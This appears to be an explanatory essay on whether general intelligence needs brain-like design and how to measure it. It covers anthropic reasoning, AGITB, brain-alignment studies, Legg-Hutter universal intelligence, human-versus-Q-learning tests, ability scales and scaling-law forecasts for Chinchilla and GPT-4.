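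Their main objection is to premise 2. Suppose intelligence is so improbable that it evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. In a large enough universe it still evolves somewhere, and every civilization that evolves will find that evolution produced intelligence on its planet, however unlikely that was. We therefore seem unable to infer from our own origin whether intelligence is easy or nearly impossible to evolve.

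### Reasoning from one's own existence

Whether our existence is uninformative depends on a dispute in philosophy. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), each observer should treat their own case as a random draw from a reference class, a group of observers such as "humans" or "evolved intelligent beings". Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), an observer's existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

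Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. Each person knows this and then learns that their room is one of the first ten.

| What the person knows | Probability of heads under SSA | Probability of heads under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Only the set-up | 1/2 | 1/101 |
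| That their room is among the first ten | 100/101 | 1/2 |

Under SSA, heads and tails start out equally probable. A low room number has probability 1 after heads and 1/100 after tails, so it favors heads by a factor of 100. Under SIA, tails starts out 100 times more probable because it creates 100 times as many people, and the low room number cancels that advantage.

Suppose a universe has a thousand life-bearing planets, and any inhabited planets have equal populations. Intelligence evolves on all thousand under the "easy" hypothesis and on only one under the "hard" hypothesis, and the two hypotheses start out equally probable. Under SSA, the odds stay even because every observer on either hypothesis lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. Under SIA, the probability of the easy hypothesis rises to 99.9% because it implies a thousand times as many observers.

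If the hard hypothesis allows intelligence to evolve on only one planet in 10^1000, SIA favors the easy hypothesis by a factor of 10^1000. Other evidence could favor the hard hypothesis by a factor of a trillion trillion without changing the conclusion, so SIA would settle a question about biology almost regardless of the biological evidence. SIA also makes it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, as long as the prior probability of this was above zero. These consequences are a good reason not to rest the evolutionary argument on SIA alone, though some philosophers accept them.

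SSA also has a problem, because its answers can depend on the choice of reference class. Even under SSA, the objection to premise 2 works only if the universe is big. If the universe would probably have no observers under the hard hypothesis, our existence is evidence against that hypothesis.

### Crows, octopuses and the age of the Earth

Under SSA, evidence is useful only if observers were not bound to find it. Every step in our own ancestry had to happen for us to be here, but other animals did not have to become intelligent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The ancestors of crows split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into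 a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube.

Evolution got from a simple nervous system to flexible learning and tool use more than once, so that step was probably not extraordinarily hard. The step from there to human-level intelligence may still have been hard. Shulman and Bostrom warn that octopus or crow brains may work in ways that do not scale up, much as the methods of a chess program do not extend to other tasks. The common ancestor of these animals also already had a nervous system, and evolving one may itself have taken a lot of luck.

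For the necessity claim, the animals are evidence that quite different arrangements of neurons can support flexible learning. Because all of them have neurons, they provide no evidence about designs without neurons.

The timing of our own evolution also suggests that intelligence did not need very many hard steps. Suppose it needed *n* steps, one after another, each of which would normally take longer than the Earth stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them by time *t* is then roughly proportional to *t^n*. If the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and humans appeared after 4.4 billion, then among similar planets where intelligence evolves, the fraction where it evolves this early is (4.4/5.5)^n. That is 21% for seven steps but only about 1% for twenty. This does not limit how hard each step was, so even a single step could have been extremely improbable.

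Under SSA, the record gives the evolutionary argument some support, mainly by ruling out particular ways in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve. This doesn't favor one design program over another, because there could be an easy path to intelligent brains even if no other design works.

### Birds and airplanes

Moravec compared AI with flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible long before people managed it. A gull and an airliner both stay up because their wings push air downward, but the gull flaps its wings for thrust and the airliner uses engines. Engineers kept one part of the natural mechanism and replaced another, so whether an airplane is "bird-like" depends on which part someone has in mind. The same is true of "brain-like". "Only systems made of neurons can be generally intelligent" is a much stronger claim than "only systems that learn to predict their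 inputs can be". A generally intelligent neural network on a digital computer would be a counterexample to the first claim but could be consistent with the second.

The comparison is weaker as a reason for confidence. Anyone could see whether a machine had left the ground, and the Wright brothers could measure a small wing's lift and drag in a wind tunnel before they had a working airplane. Researchers have no agreed equivalent of lift for general intelligence. Flight had also evolved independently several times, with very different wings, which was already evidence that it did not require feathers. Only one surviving species has human-level intelligence. Finally, people choose the airplane as their example because they know it worked. A pessimist could instead choose self-reproduction, which bacteria can do in under an hour and no machine can yet do from raw materials.

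### The case for staying close to the brain

In *The modern phlogiston*, published in The Conversation, the engineer and neuroscientist Colin Hales draws the opposite lesson from flight. A pilot who flies from Melbourne to London in a simulator is still in Melbourne, and a computed model of fire doesn't burn anything. Hales thinks AGI researchers make the same mistake when they expect a computed model of thinking to think. He complains that they have put vast effort into computers and almost none into the alternative, building artificial brain tissue from inorganic materials. This tissue would reproduce the brain's physics, including the electrical pulses between neurons and the electromagnetic fields around them.

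The simulator argument does not work against general intelligence defined by the problems a system can solve. Although a simulated fire gives no heat, a simulated calculator gives real sums, and a correct proof is correct whatever process produced it. The complaint about the missing comparison is stronger. When Hales wrote, computers had failed for decades, but without a rival approach to compare them with, nobody could tell whether computation was the cause. That failure is also much less complete now.

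Working artificial tissue would by itself prove only that brain physics is sufficient. To show that computation is inadequate, Hales would need tissue that solved problems an accurate digital simulation of the same tissue could not.

In *AGITB*, Šprogar (2026) stays close to the brain for a simpler reason. Neuron-based systems are the only ones known to support a broad range of cognitive abilities, so he thinks it may be premature to look for criteria that ignore architecture. His Artificial General Intelligence Testbed (AGITB) gives a system a stream of ten-bit inputs, without information about what they mean, and the system has to predict the next one. It must meet twelve requirements, most of them 5,000 times without failure. The tests compare copies of the system with each other rather than with human scores. In one test, a copy that has learned a sequence must do better than an untaught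 copy at predicting what follows a slightly corrupted version of it.

Šprogar reports that no artificial system has passed, and holds that biological brains meet the requirements. Large language models fail immediately because a system must begin with no knowledge of its environment, and they are already trained. He also argues that they violate a requirement that every input leave a permanent trace, since they discard old text when their input window fills up.

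Some of the requirements are reasonable for any general learner, such as applying a learned rule to an input the system has never seen. Others seem to be based on how neurons work. A real neuron cannot fire again immediately, so AGITB fails any system that can learn a repeating sequence in which the same bit is on twice in a row. Šprogar concedes that nothing with a fixed amount of memory can keep a permanent trace of everything. AGITB also excludes systems that learned things before the test, which seems unreasonable because human adults have prior learning too.

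Failing AGITB is therefore weak evidence against a design that doesn't resemble the brain. Šprogar says his requirements appear necessary for moving beyond narrow behavior, but a pretrained system that solved a very wide range of unfamiliar problems would be a counterexample. Neurons were a good place to start because only they had a record of success, but that record gives us little reason to expect other designs to fail.

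### Do better networks become more brain-like?

If only brain-like systems can be generally intelligent, AI should tend to become more brain-like as it improves. Vision researchers have data on a small part of this prediction. They compare object-recognition networks with recordings from inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a region primates use to recognize objects.

The early results fitted the prediction. In *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (2014), Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte compared 35 model representations on 96 images. The representations that resembled IT more closely were better at separating animate from inanimate things, with a correlation of 0.75 for human IT and 0.68 for monkey IT. This only weakly supports the necessity claim, because IT groups images by category, and any representation that does the same will both resemble IT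 and categorize well.

In *Brain-Score* (2018), Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues tested more advanced networks. They used recordings from 168 neurons in IT and 88 in V4, an earlier visual area, made while two macaques viewed 2,560 images. For each neuron, they fitted a linear formula that predicted its response from the activity inside a network, then checked the formula on new images. The overall brain score also included how well the network's pattern of errors matched people's. Among networks below 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing photographs, the correlation between accuracy and brain score was 0.92. Above 70% there was no significant correlation, and the most accurate network, at 82.9%, ranked only 13th on brain score.

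Later work found an actual decline. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) compared 135 networks with recordings from two other monkeys, each shown 14 images in many positions. The more accurate networks predicted the neurons less well. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) extended the comparison to hundreds of networks, of which 111 matched human accuracy and four exceeded it. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, was no closer to IT than a network from 2019. The most accurate networks also relied more on backgrounds, textures and printed labels, which people did not mark as important for recognizing the object.

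These networks refute the narrow claim that only vision resembling that of primates can recognize objects as accurately as people do. They cannot refute the general claim, because object recognition is a single skill, but they make it somewhat less likely, since its supporters had reason to expect the early trend to continue.

The decline may depend on how researchers measure it. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) compared over 600 networks with eight sets of human and macaque recordings and found that brain alignment levelled off. It plotted alignment against training data, network size and computation, whereas Linsley's team plotted it against accuracy, so both results could be right. CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops inspired by the visual system, aligned well after very little training, while transformers,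 the architecture behind most large language models, lagged. The gap narrowed with more training, and transformers could overtake CORnet-S. These results are more consistent with brain-like structure helping when data are scarce than with it being necessary.

Researchers can also deliberately make networks more brain-like. In the 2023 experiments, Linsley and colleagues trained six networks to rely on the parts of images that people had marked as important. These networks predicted the activity of IT neurons better than any of the others, and the training method did not reduce their accuracy. Evidently, networks can be highly accurate with either more or less brain-like vision.

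All of this assumes that alignment scores measure how brain-like a network is, which is doubtful. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people who had watched over a thousand short videos. By the usual linear method, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as other people's brains did, and models with very different designs effectively tied. The team then looked at how closely each brain region's activity was related to that of every other region. This pattern was very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce it.

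Size alone can also raise a model's score. Larger language models often predict brain activity better, but *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment that compared trained models with untrained ones of the same architecture and dimensions. Once the researchers controlled for the number of dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. A larger model gives the fitting procedure more numbers to use, so it can score higher without working any more like a brain.

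An alignment score, high or low, is therefore weak evidence about a system's mechanism. Someone who thinks general intelligence requires a brain-like design has to say which features of the brain are essential before anyone can look for a generally intelligent system that lacks them.

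## Measuring generality without human scores

Resemblance to the brain is weak evidence of general intelligence, so a tester might instead ignore how a machine works, give it a very wide range of problems and add up the results. The tester then has to decide how much each problem counts. Equal weights are impossible because there are infinitely many problems, and unequal weights need a justification.

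### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took their weights from the theory of computation. They describe every problem as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, the agent responds with an action, and the exchange repeats. Chess fits this description if a win brings a reward, and so does almost any other game, puzzle or job. They define an agent's universal intelligence as

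Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

where:

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far;
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward;
- E is the set of environments that a computer can simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1;
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ;
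- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ on a chosen general-purpose computer, the reference machine;
- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the resulting score, between 0 and 1.

Each additional bit in an environment's program halves the environment's weight, as in the Solomonoff prior. This follows Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. Legg and Hutter want a measure on which agents do well on average if they favor simple explanations of what they have seen in an unfamiliar environment. Good reasoning can still lead to a bad result in any single environment. In their example, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Saying yes earns the note, so an intelligent person learns to say yes, but at the thirteenth note the man shoots them for saying it. A less intelligent person who missed the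 pattern might survive by luck. Averaging over many environments reduces the effect of such luck.

The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not how hard it is. An elaborate environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy. Specialized systems score badly on this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would do very well in one low-weight environment but miss even trivial patterns in the others.

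A toy version has three environments. Each lasts ten rounds, and in every round the agent presses a left or right button and can earn 0.1.

- "Right" pays for every press of the right button.
- "Switch" pays for every press that differs from the one before, so the first press earns nothing.
- "Gate" depends on the first press alone. If it is left, Gate pays in every round, and if it is right, Gate never pays.

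One agent, Stubborn, always presses left. The other, Learner, starts with right, repeats any press that earned a reward and changes buttons after any press that did not. In Switch, Learner therefore alternates between changing buttons, which earns a reward, and repeating its last press, which earns nothing, so it gets five rewards in ten rounds.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Learner's reward | Stubborn's reward |
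|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Switch | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gate | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 1 |

Learner scores 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 0.5 = 0.3125. Stubborn scores 1/32, or about 0.031, a tenth as much.

AIXI, which uses the same weights to choose its actions, gets the highest possible score. In the toy example, it would press right first and, if that earned nothing, change buttons on every later press. Its score would be 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.3625.

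Programmers have built rough approximations of AIXI. Hutter (2012) reports in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that one learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without receiving the rules. He describes the intelligence measure as "formal, objective and non-anthropocentric".

### The choice of reference machine

Nobody can compute K for every environment, for the same reason that nobody can compute the exact weights of the Solomonoff prior. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true score without reaching it.

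Legg and Hutter suggest two workable substitutes. One is to generate programs at random and test the agent in the environments they describe. The other is to replace K with a computable measure that counts a program's running time as well as its length. José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, which asks for the next letter in series such as "a, d, g, j", had already used a measure of this kind to rate the difficulty of its questions. These substitutes make the score less accurate, but it still means roughly the same thing.

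The dependence on the reference machine is a deeper problem. Suppose the tester switches to a machine on which Gate takes 1 bit, Right 3 and Switch 4. Both agents behave as before and earn the same rewards, but Learner now scores 1/8 × 1 + 1/16 × 0.5, or about 0.16, while Stubborn scores 1/2. An AIXI agent built for the first machine would score only 0.18 on the second, so an agent that never learns would easily beat it.

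In prediction, enough data will usually overcome the effect of the choice of machine, but no data can correct the weights in Υ, because they are part of the definition of Υ. Adding 10 bits to the length of an environment's shortest program cuts that environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the problem is about as bad as it could be. For any AIXI agent, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. The proof uses an environment like Gate, which pays forever unless the agent's first action is the one that AIXI would take. And for any computable agent, including one that does nothing, there is a machine on which its score comes as close to the maximum as anyone likes. The construction works like this:

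1. Choose any rule of behavior, such as "do nothing".
2. Define an environment that acts like the usual weighted mixture of all environments while the agent obeys the rule, but pays nothing forever after the first violation.
3. Choose a reference machine on which this environment has such a short program that it gets, say, 99% of the weight.
4. An agent that breaks the rule can now expect a reward of at most 0.01, so the best policy is to obey whenever obeying promises more than that.

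Experience does not correct the agent's expectations, because the threatening environment looks exactly like the ordinary mixture until the agent breaks the rule. On a machine like this, AIXI could settle for predicting only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, when random guessing would get half. Requiring the new machine to imitate an ordinary one with a short translation program would not help, because for a threat of this strength the translation takes only about 7 bits.

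Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective", though Hutter had called it objective three years earlier. Their conclusion seems slightly too strong. In 2007 Legg and Hutter conceded that rankings could change with the machine, but they expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. That expectation could still be right, because the machines in the 2015 proofs are contrived. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. A tester can still learn something about the agents by naming the machine in advance, or by getting the same ranking on several ordinary machines, but a tester who picks the machine after seeing how the agents behave can make almost any of them win.

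Any ranking of general problem-solvers depends on a judgment about which problems matter more. Without weights, we could call one agent better than another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Learner is better than Stubborn by this standard if Gate is excluded. But Leike and Hutter proved that when all computable environments are included, no agent is better than another in this sense. Whenever a rival seems better than an agent, some environment rewards the agent at the point where their actions first differ and punishes the rival forever.

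Simplicity is a debatable basis for that judgment. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Even if we should prefer simple explanations, it doesn't follow that simple environments should carry the most weight in a test. Running a hospital takes a long program to describe, but most people would give it more weight than Switch.

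### People against Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues applied a simplified version of these ideas by giving people and an algorithm the same test. In each exercise, two characters, Good and Evil, moved through a small network of cells in the same repeating pattern, with Good leaving positive rewards and Evil negative ones. The subject also moved from cell to cell and had to work out which character was which and where Good would go next. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and a subject moving at random would average 0.

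The test had seven exercises with three to nine cells each, and 350 moves in all. Twenty students and staff from a university department each took a different, randomly generated version. They saw colored squares and neutral symbols, with no image such as a skull to identify Evil. The researchers ran Q-learning, a simple algorithm, on the same twenty versions. It keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation, and updates the matching entry after each action. The researchers had tuned its two settings by trying 400 combinations on similar environments.

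Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.51). The two may still differ in ability, since the published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from an advantage of roughly 0.05 for people to one of roughly 0.09 for Q-learning. This interval excludes the overwhelming human advantage that most readers would have expected. Both did worse on more complex patterns, with complexity measured by how far a standard program could compress them, and the effect was stronger for Q-learning.

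Either the test measured general intelligence poorly, or people are not much more intelligent than Q-learning. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, who do not consider Q-learning very intelligent, concluded that the test was probably not general enough. Some details also favored the algorithm. In *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, a Spanish master's thesis on the same experiment, Insa Cabrera (2011) reports that most participants said they had not understood how the exercises worked until about halfway through. A longer test would have given them more time to use what they had worked out, but it might have helped Q-learning even more. In a separate trial of 10,000 moves in one eight-cell environment, Q-learning's average rose slowly to about 0.625, compared with roughly 0.5 for a fixed rule that followed Good.

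Insa Cabrera suspected that the weights were the main problem, because a generator that favors simple environments will almost never produce one in which knowledge from an earlier exercise helps, or in which other characters respond to what the subject does. He expected people to do best in these situations. He proposed adjusting the difficulty to each subject and adding other learning agents to the environments.

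He also wrote that he took the great superiority of humans for granted, without needing a test. He was therefore using human performance to judge the test rather than the machine. This need not be a mistake. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) applies the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's advice on replacing vague concepts with exact ones. The exact concept should fit most cases people agree on, but it can depart from ordinary usage where that is scientifically fruitful. For example, zoologists got a more useful category when they stopped counting whales as fish. A measure that rated Q-learning as equal to people might likewise be worth adopting if it led to new laws or predictions, but the 2011 test offered none.

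Other evidence for human superiority does not treat people as the standard. Tabular Q-learning, the form tested, has to try actions in a situation before it learns anything about them. Chess has far too many positions for such a table, yet people learn chess along with thousands of other things. If generality is defined by the range of problems a system can learn to solve, people are well ahead. The researchers were right to blame the test, because its seven small exercises covered too little of that range to show this.

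The result is much weaker evidence against Υ itself, because seven exercises are a tiny sample of all computable environments. Legg and Hutter had suggested that people might not score very high compared with some machine-learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialized for human senses. Someone could therefore accept both their weights and a low human score, though anyone who thinks language and cooperation should count for more would reject the weights.

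### Demands, rankings and hours

More recent scales start from tasks that people actually set, and they differ mainly in how they measure difficulty. ADeLe, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, rates tasks by what they demand. As *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) explains, a language model reads each test question and uses published rubrics to rate 18 demands, such as quantitative reasoning or attention, on levels from 0 to "5+". The ratings depend on the question and how it is scored, not on who answers it correctly. A tester can then see at what level of each demand a system begins to fail, which gives a profile instead of a single score.

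The levels were still meant to correspond roughly to human success rates, and Romero and colleagues try to make this correspondence exact. They define a question's level as

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly and B is a base that they estimate separately for each demand. If B is 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2. Nobody has tested the whole world, so they took results from international school assessments and other tests and had a language model adjust them for differences in age, schooling, health and so on. They checked the method by extrapolating from subgroups to larger samples with known results, and report low errors for the best versions. After calibration, the knowledge of current AI systems ranked higher relative to people than their other abilities did.

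This formula stops working above the human range. If nobody can answer a question, p is zero and L is infinite. With B at 10, a question that only one person in eight billion could answer would be at level 9.9. The practical limit is much lower, because a sample of a few thousand people is unlikely to include anyone with a one-in-a-million ability. The rubrics could still describe more demanding tasks, but they currently put everything at the top into one category, "5+".

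Romero and colleagues defend human units by comparing them to horsepower. James Watt based that unit on horses, but it can now describe the power of a mill or a light bulb. Horsepower is a fixed amount of work per second, so engineers can measure it without a horse. For a demand scale to work the same way above the human range, its rubrics would have to define units that are equally independent of people.

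A scale can also do without people by ranking models and tasks against each other. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, gives every model an ability *a* and every task a difficulty *d*. In its simplest version, the probability that the model solves the task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

If a model's ability *a* equals a task's difficulty *d*, the model succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if it is two units higher, 88%. A computer finds the values of *a* and *d* that best fit a record of which models solved which tasks. This works just as well above the human range, as long as some models solve tasks that others fail.

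The resulting numbers have no fixed zero, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. They also depend on which models are in the record, and Romero and colleagues consider AI progress too fast for a population of models to be a stable reference point. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that scores may shift as the population changes. He suggests that a system's "IQ" could be the percentage of compared systems that are less intelligent than it is. An unchanged system that outranked 90 of 100 others would fall from 90 to 45 if 100 better ones appeared.

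Relative scales have a weakness when used to compare design programs. If nearly all the models in the record are large neural networks trained on similar text, the scale measures how difficult tasks are for such networks. A symbolic system might solve some of the hardest tasks and fail some of the easiest. No single value of *a* would describe it well, and its score would depend heavily on which tasks the testers included. Wang goes further and denies that any common measure is meaningful for systems built on very different ideas of intelligence. He allows comparisons of their skill at a particular task, but thinks intelligence is closer to how fast a system's skills improve with experience. A program with excellent scores may be unable to learn. Testers could measure learning without human scores by giving each system the same amount of practice on a new task and recording its improvement.

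METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, records how long skilled people need for each task in a set, mostly in software, and which tasks a model completes. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate and reports its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis in which time horizons doubled about every seven months. At that rate, going from one hour to a 40-hour working week would take a little over five doublings, or about three years.

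Hours are easier to understand than units of ability, and they have a true zero, but measuring them requires people to do the task. To time a one-year project properly, testers would have to employ several people for a year each. For an unsolved problem, experts could only estimate the time, and their estimates would be mostly guesswork.

Whether the time a task takes people measures its difficulty for a machine is also an empirical question. It seems to do so fairly well for current models, whose success rates fall steadily as tasks get longer. A machine built on other principles might finish in a second a calculation that would take a person a month, yet fail at an errand that takes a person five minutes. Its success rate would have little to do with task length, so its time horizon would mean very little.

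### One quantity or many

Legg and Hutter add rewards from chess to rewards from every other environment, which makes sense only if results in very different environments are comparable. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, identify this as a realist assumption. Realists about intelligence hold that:

- a single computational process constitutes intelligence in every system;
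- scientists can discover what it is;
- it is meaningful to rank systems by how closely they approximate it.

Pluralists deny all three. They think intelligence consists of many different processes, each of which makes sense only in its own context, and that no universal standard exists for ranking them.

Desert ants are one of the pluralists' examples. An ant finds its way home by tracking the distances and directions it has traveled, which works well in a featureless desert. In a forest full of obstacles, an animal does better by remembering landmarks. Each method is best in its own surroundings, so pluralists deny that either animal is the better navigator overall. Realists reply that both animals are solving the same abstract problem, finding a good path under uncertainty, and differ only in how they solve it. Pluralists answer that this shared problem exists only in the analyst's description.

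The proof that no agent is better than another across all computable environments gives pluralists some support. Ranking agents overall requires weighting the environments, and nobody has found weights that everyone must accept. But the proof does not support the pluralists' stronger claim that comparing different kinds of system is meaningless. One system can do better than another at every task on a stated list, however differently the two work. Oldenburg and colleagues point out another problem with pluralism. If every strategy that succeeds in its own surroundings counts as intelligent, then so does nearly every surviving species, and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

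Someone who defines general intelligence by the range of problems a system can solve or learn to solve does not have to take a side. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defends a position of this kind. It proposes measuring how widely and reliably a model performs, without assuming that a hidden quantity called intelligence explains its performance. The basic measure is average performance over a distribution of tasks. Someone has to choose that distribution, so the average depends on a judgment about which tasks matter, just as Υ does.

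They add that an average does not show how a system fails, and propose plotting its success rate against difficulty, where difficulty reflects the resources needed to solve a task. If tasks have ten levels of difficulty, one system might solve everything up to level 5 and nothing above it, while another solves only the even-numbered levels. Both average 50%, but only the first is predictable. Dhar and colleagues define generality as 1 divided by the spread of a system's successes across difficulty, which gives the first system about 0.32 and the second about 0.16.

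The curve is useful, but this formula on its own is a poor measure of generality. A system that solved all ten levels would have the widest spread of the three and so the lowest generality, about 0.11. The formula makes sense only for comparing systems that solve about the same number of tasks.

Psychologists have a similar dispute about people. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single number called *g* summarizes this tendency. Realists think *g* is a real capacity, while pluralists consider it a convenient statistic. Oldenburg and colleagues describe how the two camps interpret the steady improvement in larger AI networks. Realists see convergence on one general ability, while pluralists see separate gains on each benchmark. Since both views can explain the improvement, it is little help in deciding between them.

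New kinds of task would be more informative. If there is one underlying ability, a system's past scores should predict its score on a task with nothing obvious in common with the earlier ones. If there are many separate abilities, the predictions should get much worse as the tasks become less alike. The comparison would need systems of several designs, because language models that learned from similar text could have the same strengths and weaknesses for that reason alone.

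## Predictions made before the result

Realists and pluralists can both explain why larger networks have improved, but they are doing so after the fact. A correct forecast would be stronger evidence for a theory, because a forecast is more likely to fail than an explanation of a known result.

Popper's model of a good test was the observation of the 1919 solar eclipse. Einstein's theory of gravity implied that starlight grazing the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, about twice the 0.87 that Newtonian physics gave. Astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun and measured a value close to Einstein's. Popper called this a risky prediction, because anyone who didn't already accept the theory would have expected a different number. He contrasted it with Alfred Adler's psychology, which could use feelings of inferiority to explain both why one man would drown a child and why another would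 die trying to save one.

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo makes the idea of risk more exact. She says a result supports a claim if it agrees with the claim and comes from a "severe" test, one that would very probably have gone worse for the claim if the claim were false. A researcher who sees the results first can adjust a theory until it fits, whether or not the theory is true. For example, a formula with five adjustable constants can usually fit any five measurements.

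The date of a forecast matters only because it prevents people from adjusting a theory to fit the result. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newtonian physics predicts. Einstein's equations gave the missing 43 arcseconds per century without any constant he could have tuned to match them, so this old fact was still a severe test of his theory. AI developers can tune almost everything, and outsiders rarely know how many versions they tried, so publishing a forecast in advance is the simplest protection against such adjustment.

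### Forecasting loss

Supporters of the scaling hypothesis have made some very precise forecasts of pretraining loss, a quantity that few people outside the field care about. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, and its loss measures how badly it does this. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. The overall loss is the average across all tokens. A token assigned a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 and one assigned 10% has a loss of 2.30, so lower is better.

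In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fitted a formula for loss to more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where:

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining;
- N is the number of parameters in the network;
- D is the number of tokens in its training text;
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every word that people write;
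- A and a set how much loss the network's limited size adds, and how quickly this shrinks as N grows;
- B and b do the same for the limited amount of text.

The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With these values, doubling the number of parameters cuts the size term by about 21%, and doubling the text cuts the data term by about 18%.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that DeepMind's existing model, Gopher, was too big for the amount of text it was trained on, so they trained a smaller one, Chinchilla, on more text. Training each took about the same amount of computation, which is roughly proportional to model size (N) times the amount of training text (D).

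| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | A/N^a | B/D^b | Forecast loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

This forecast was risky because an earlier scaling law implied a different recommendation. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a laboratory with ten times the computation should make its network 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher, scoring 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

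The published constants were less reliable than the forecast. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from a published graph and found that the constants fitted it poorly. Their own fit, which matched the data much better, gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, only 0.04 higher than the original fit does, but it puts E, the limit that the loss approaches as networks and data grow, at 1.82 instead of 1.69. The difference between the fits is about three times larger at that limit than it is for Chinchilla, so a fit of this kind is a poor guide to what an enormously larger network would do.

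OpenAI made a longer extrapolation for GPT-4. According to its March 2023 technical report, researchers fitted a curve to models trained by the same method with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. They used the curve to forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after the main run began, without any partial results from that run, and the forecast closely matched the result. If the curve had flattened anywhere between the smaller models and GPT-4, the forecast would have been too low. The claim that loss falls predictably therefore passed a severe test.

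### From loss to abilities

A network with a low loss might still be unable to do much. The case for scaling combines three claims:

- loss falls predictably as networks, text and computation grow;
- abilities follow from loss;
- general intelligence follows from the other two.

In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) does not dispute the scaling curves, but argues that current benchmarks leave out many of the properties a general intelligence would need. He ends with five predictions, and for each he names a family of benchmarks and a result that would count against the prediction.

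OpenAI's researchers used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, at several levels of difficulty. The forecasts were good except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. The researchers also reported a task on which extrapolation would have failed, which was to judge whether a bet had been wise given the odds, even if it happened to lose. Larger models had been doing worse at this than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did very well.

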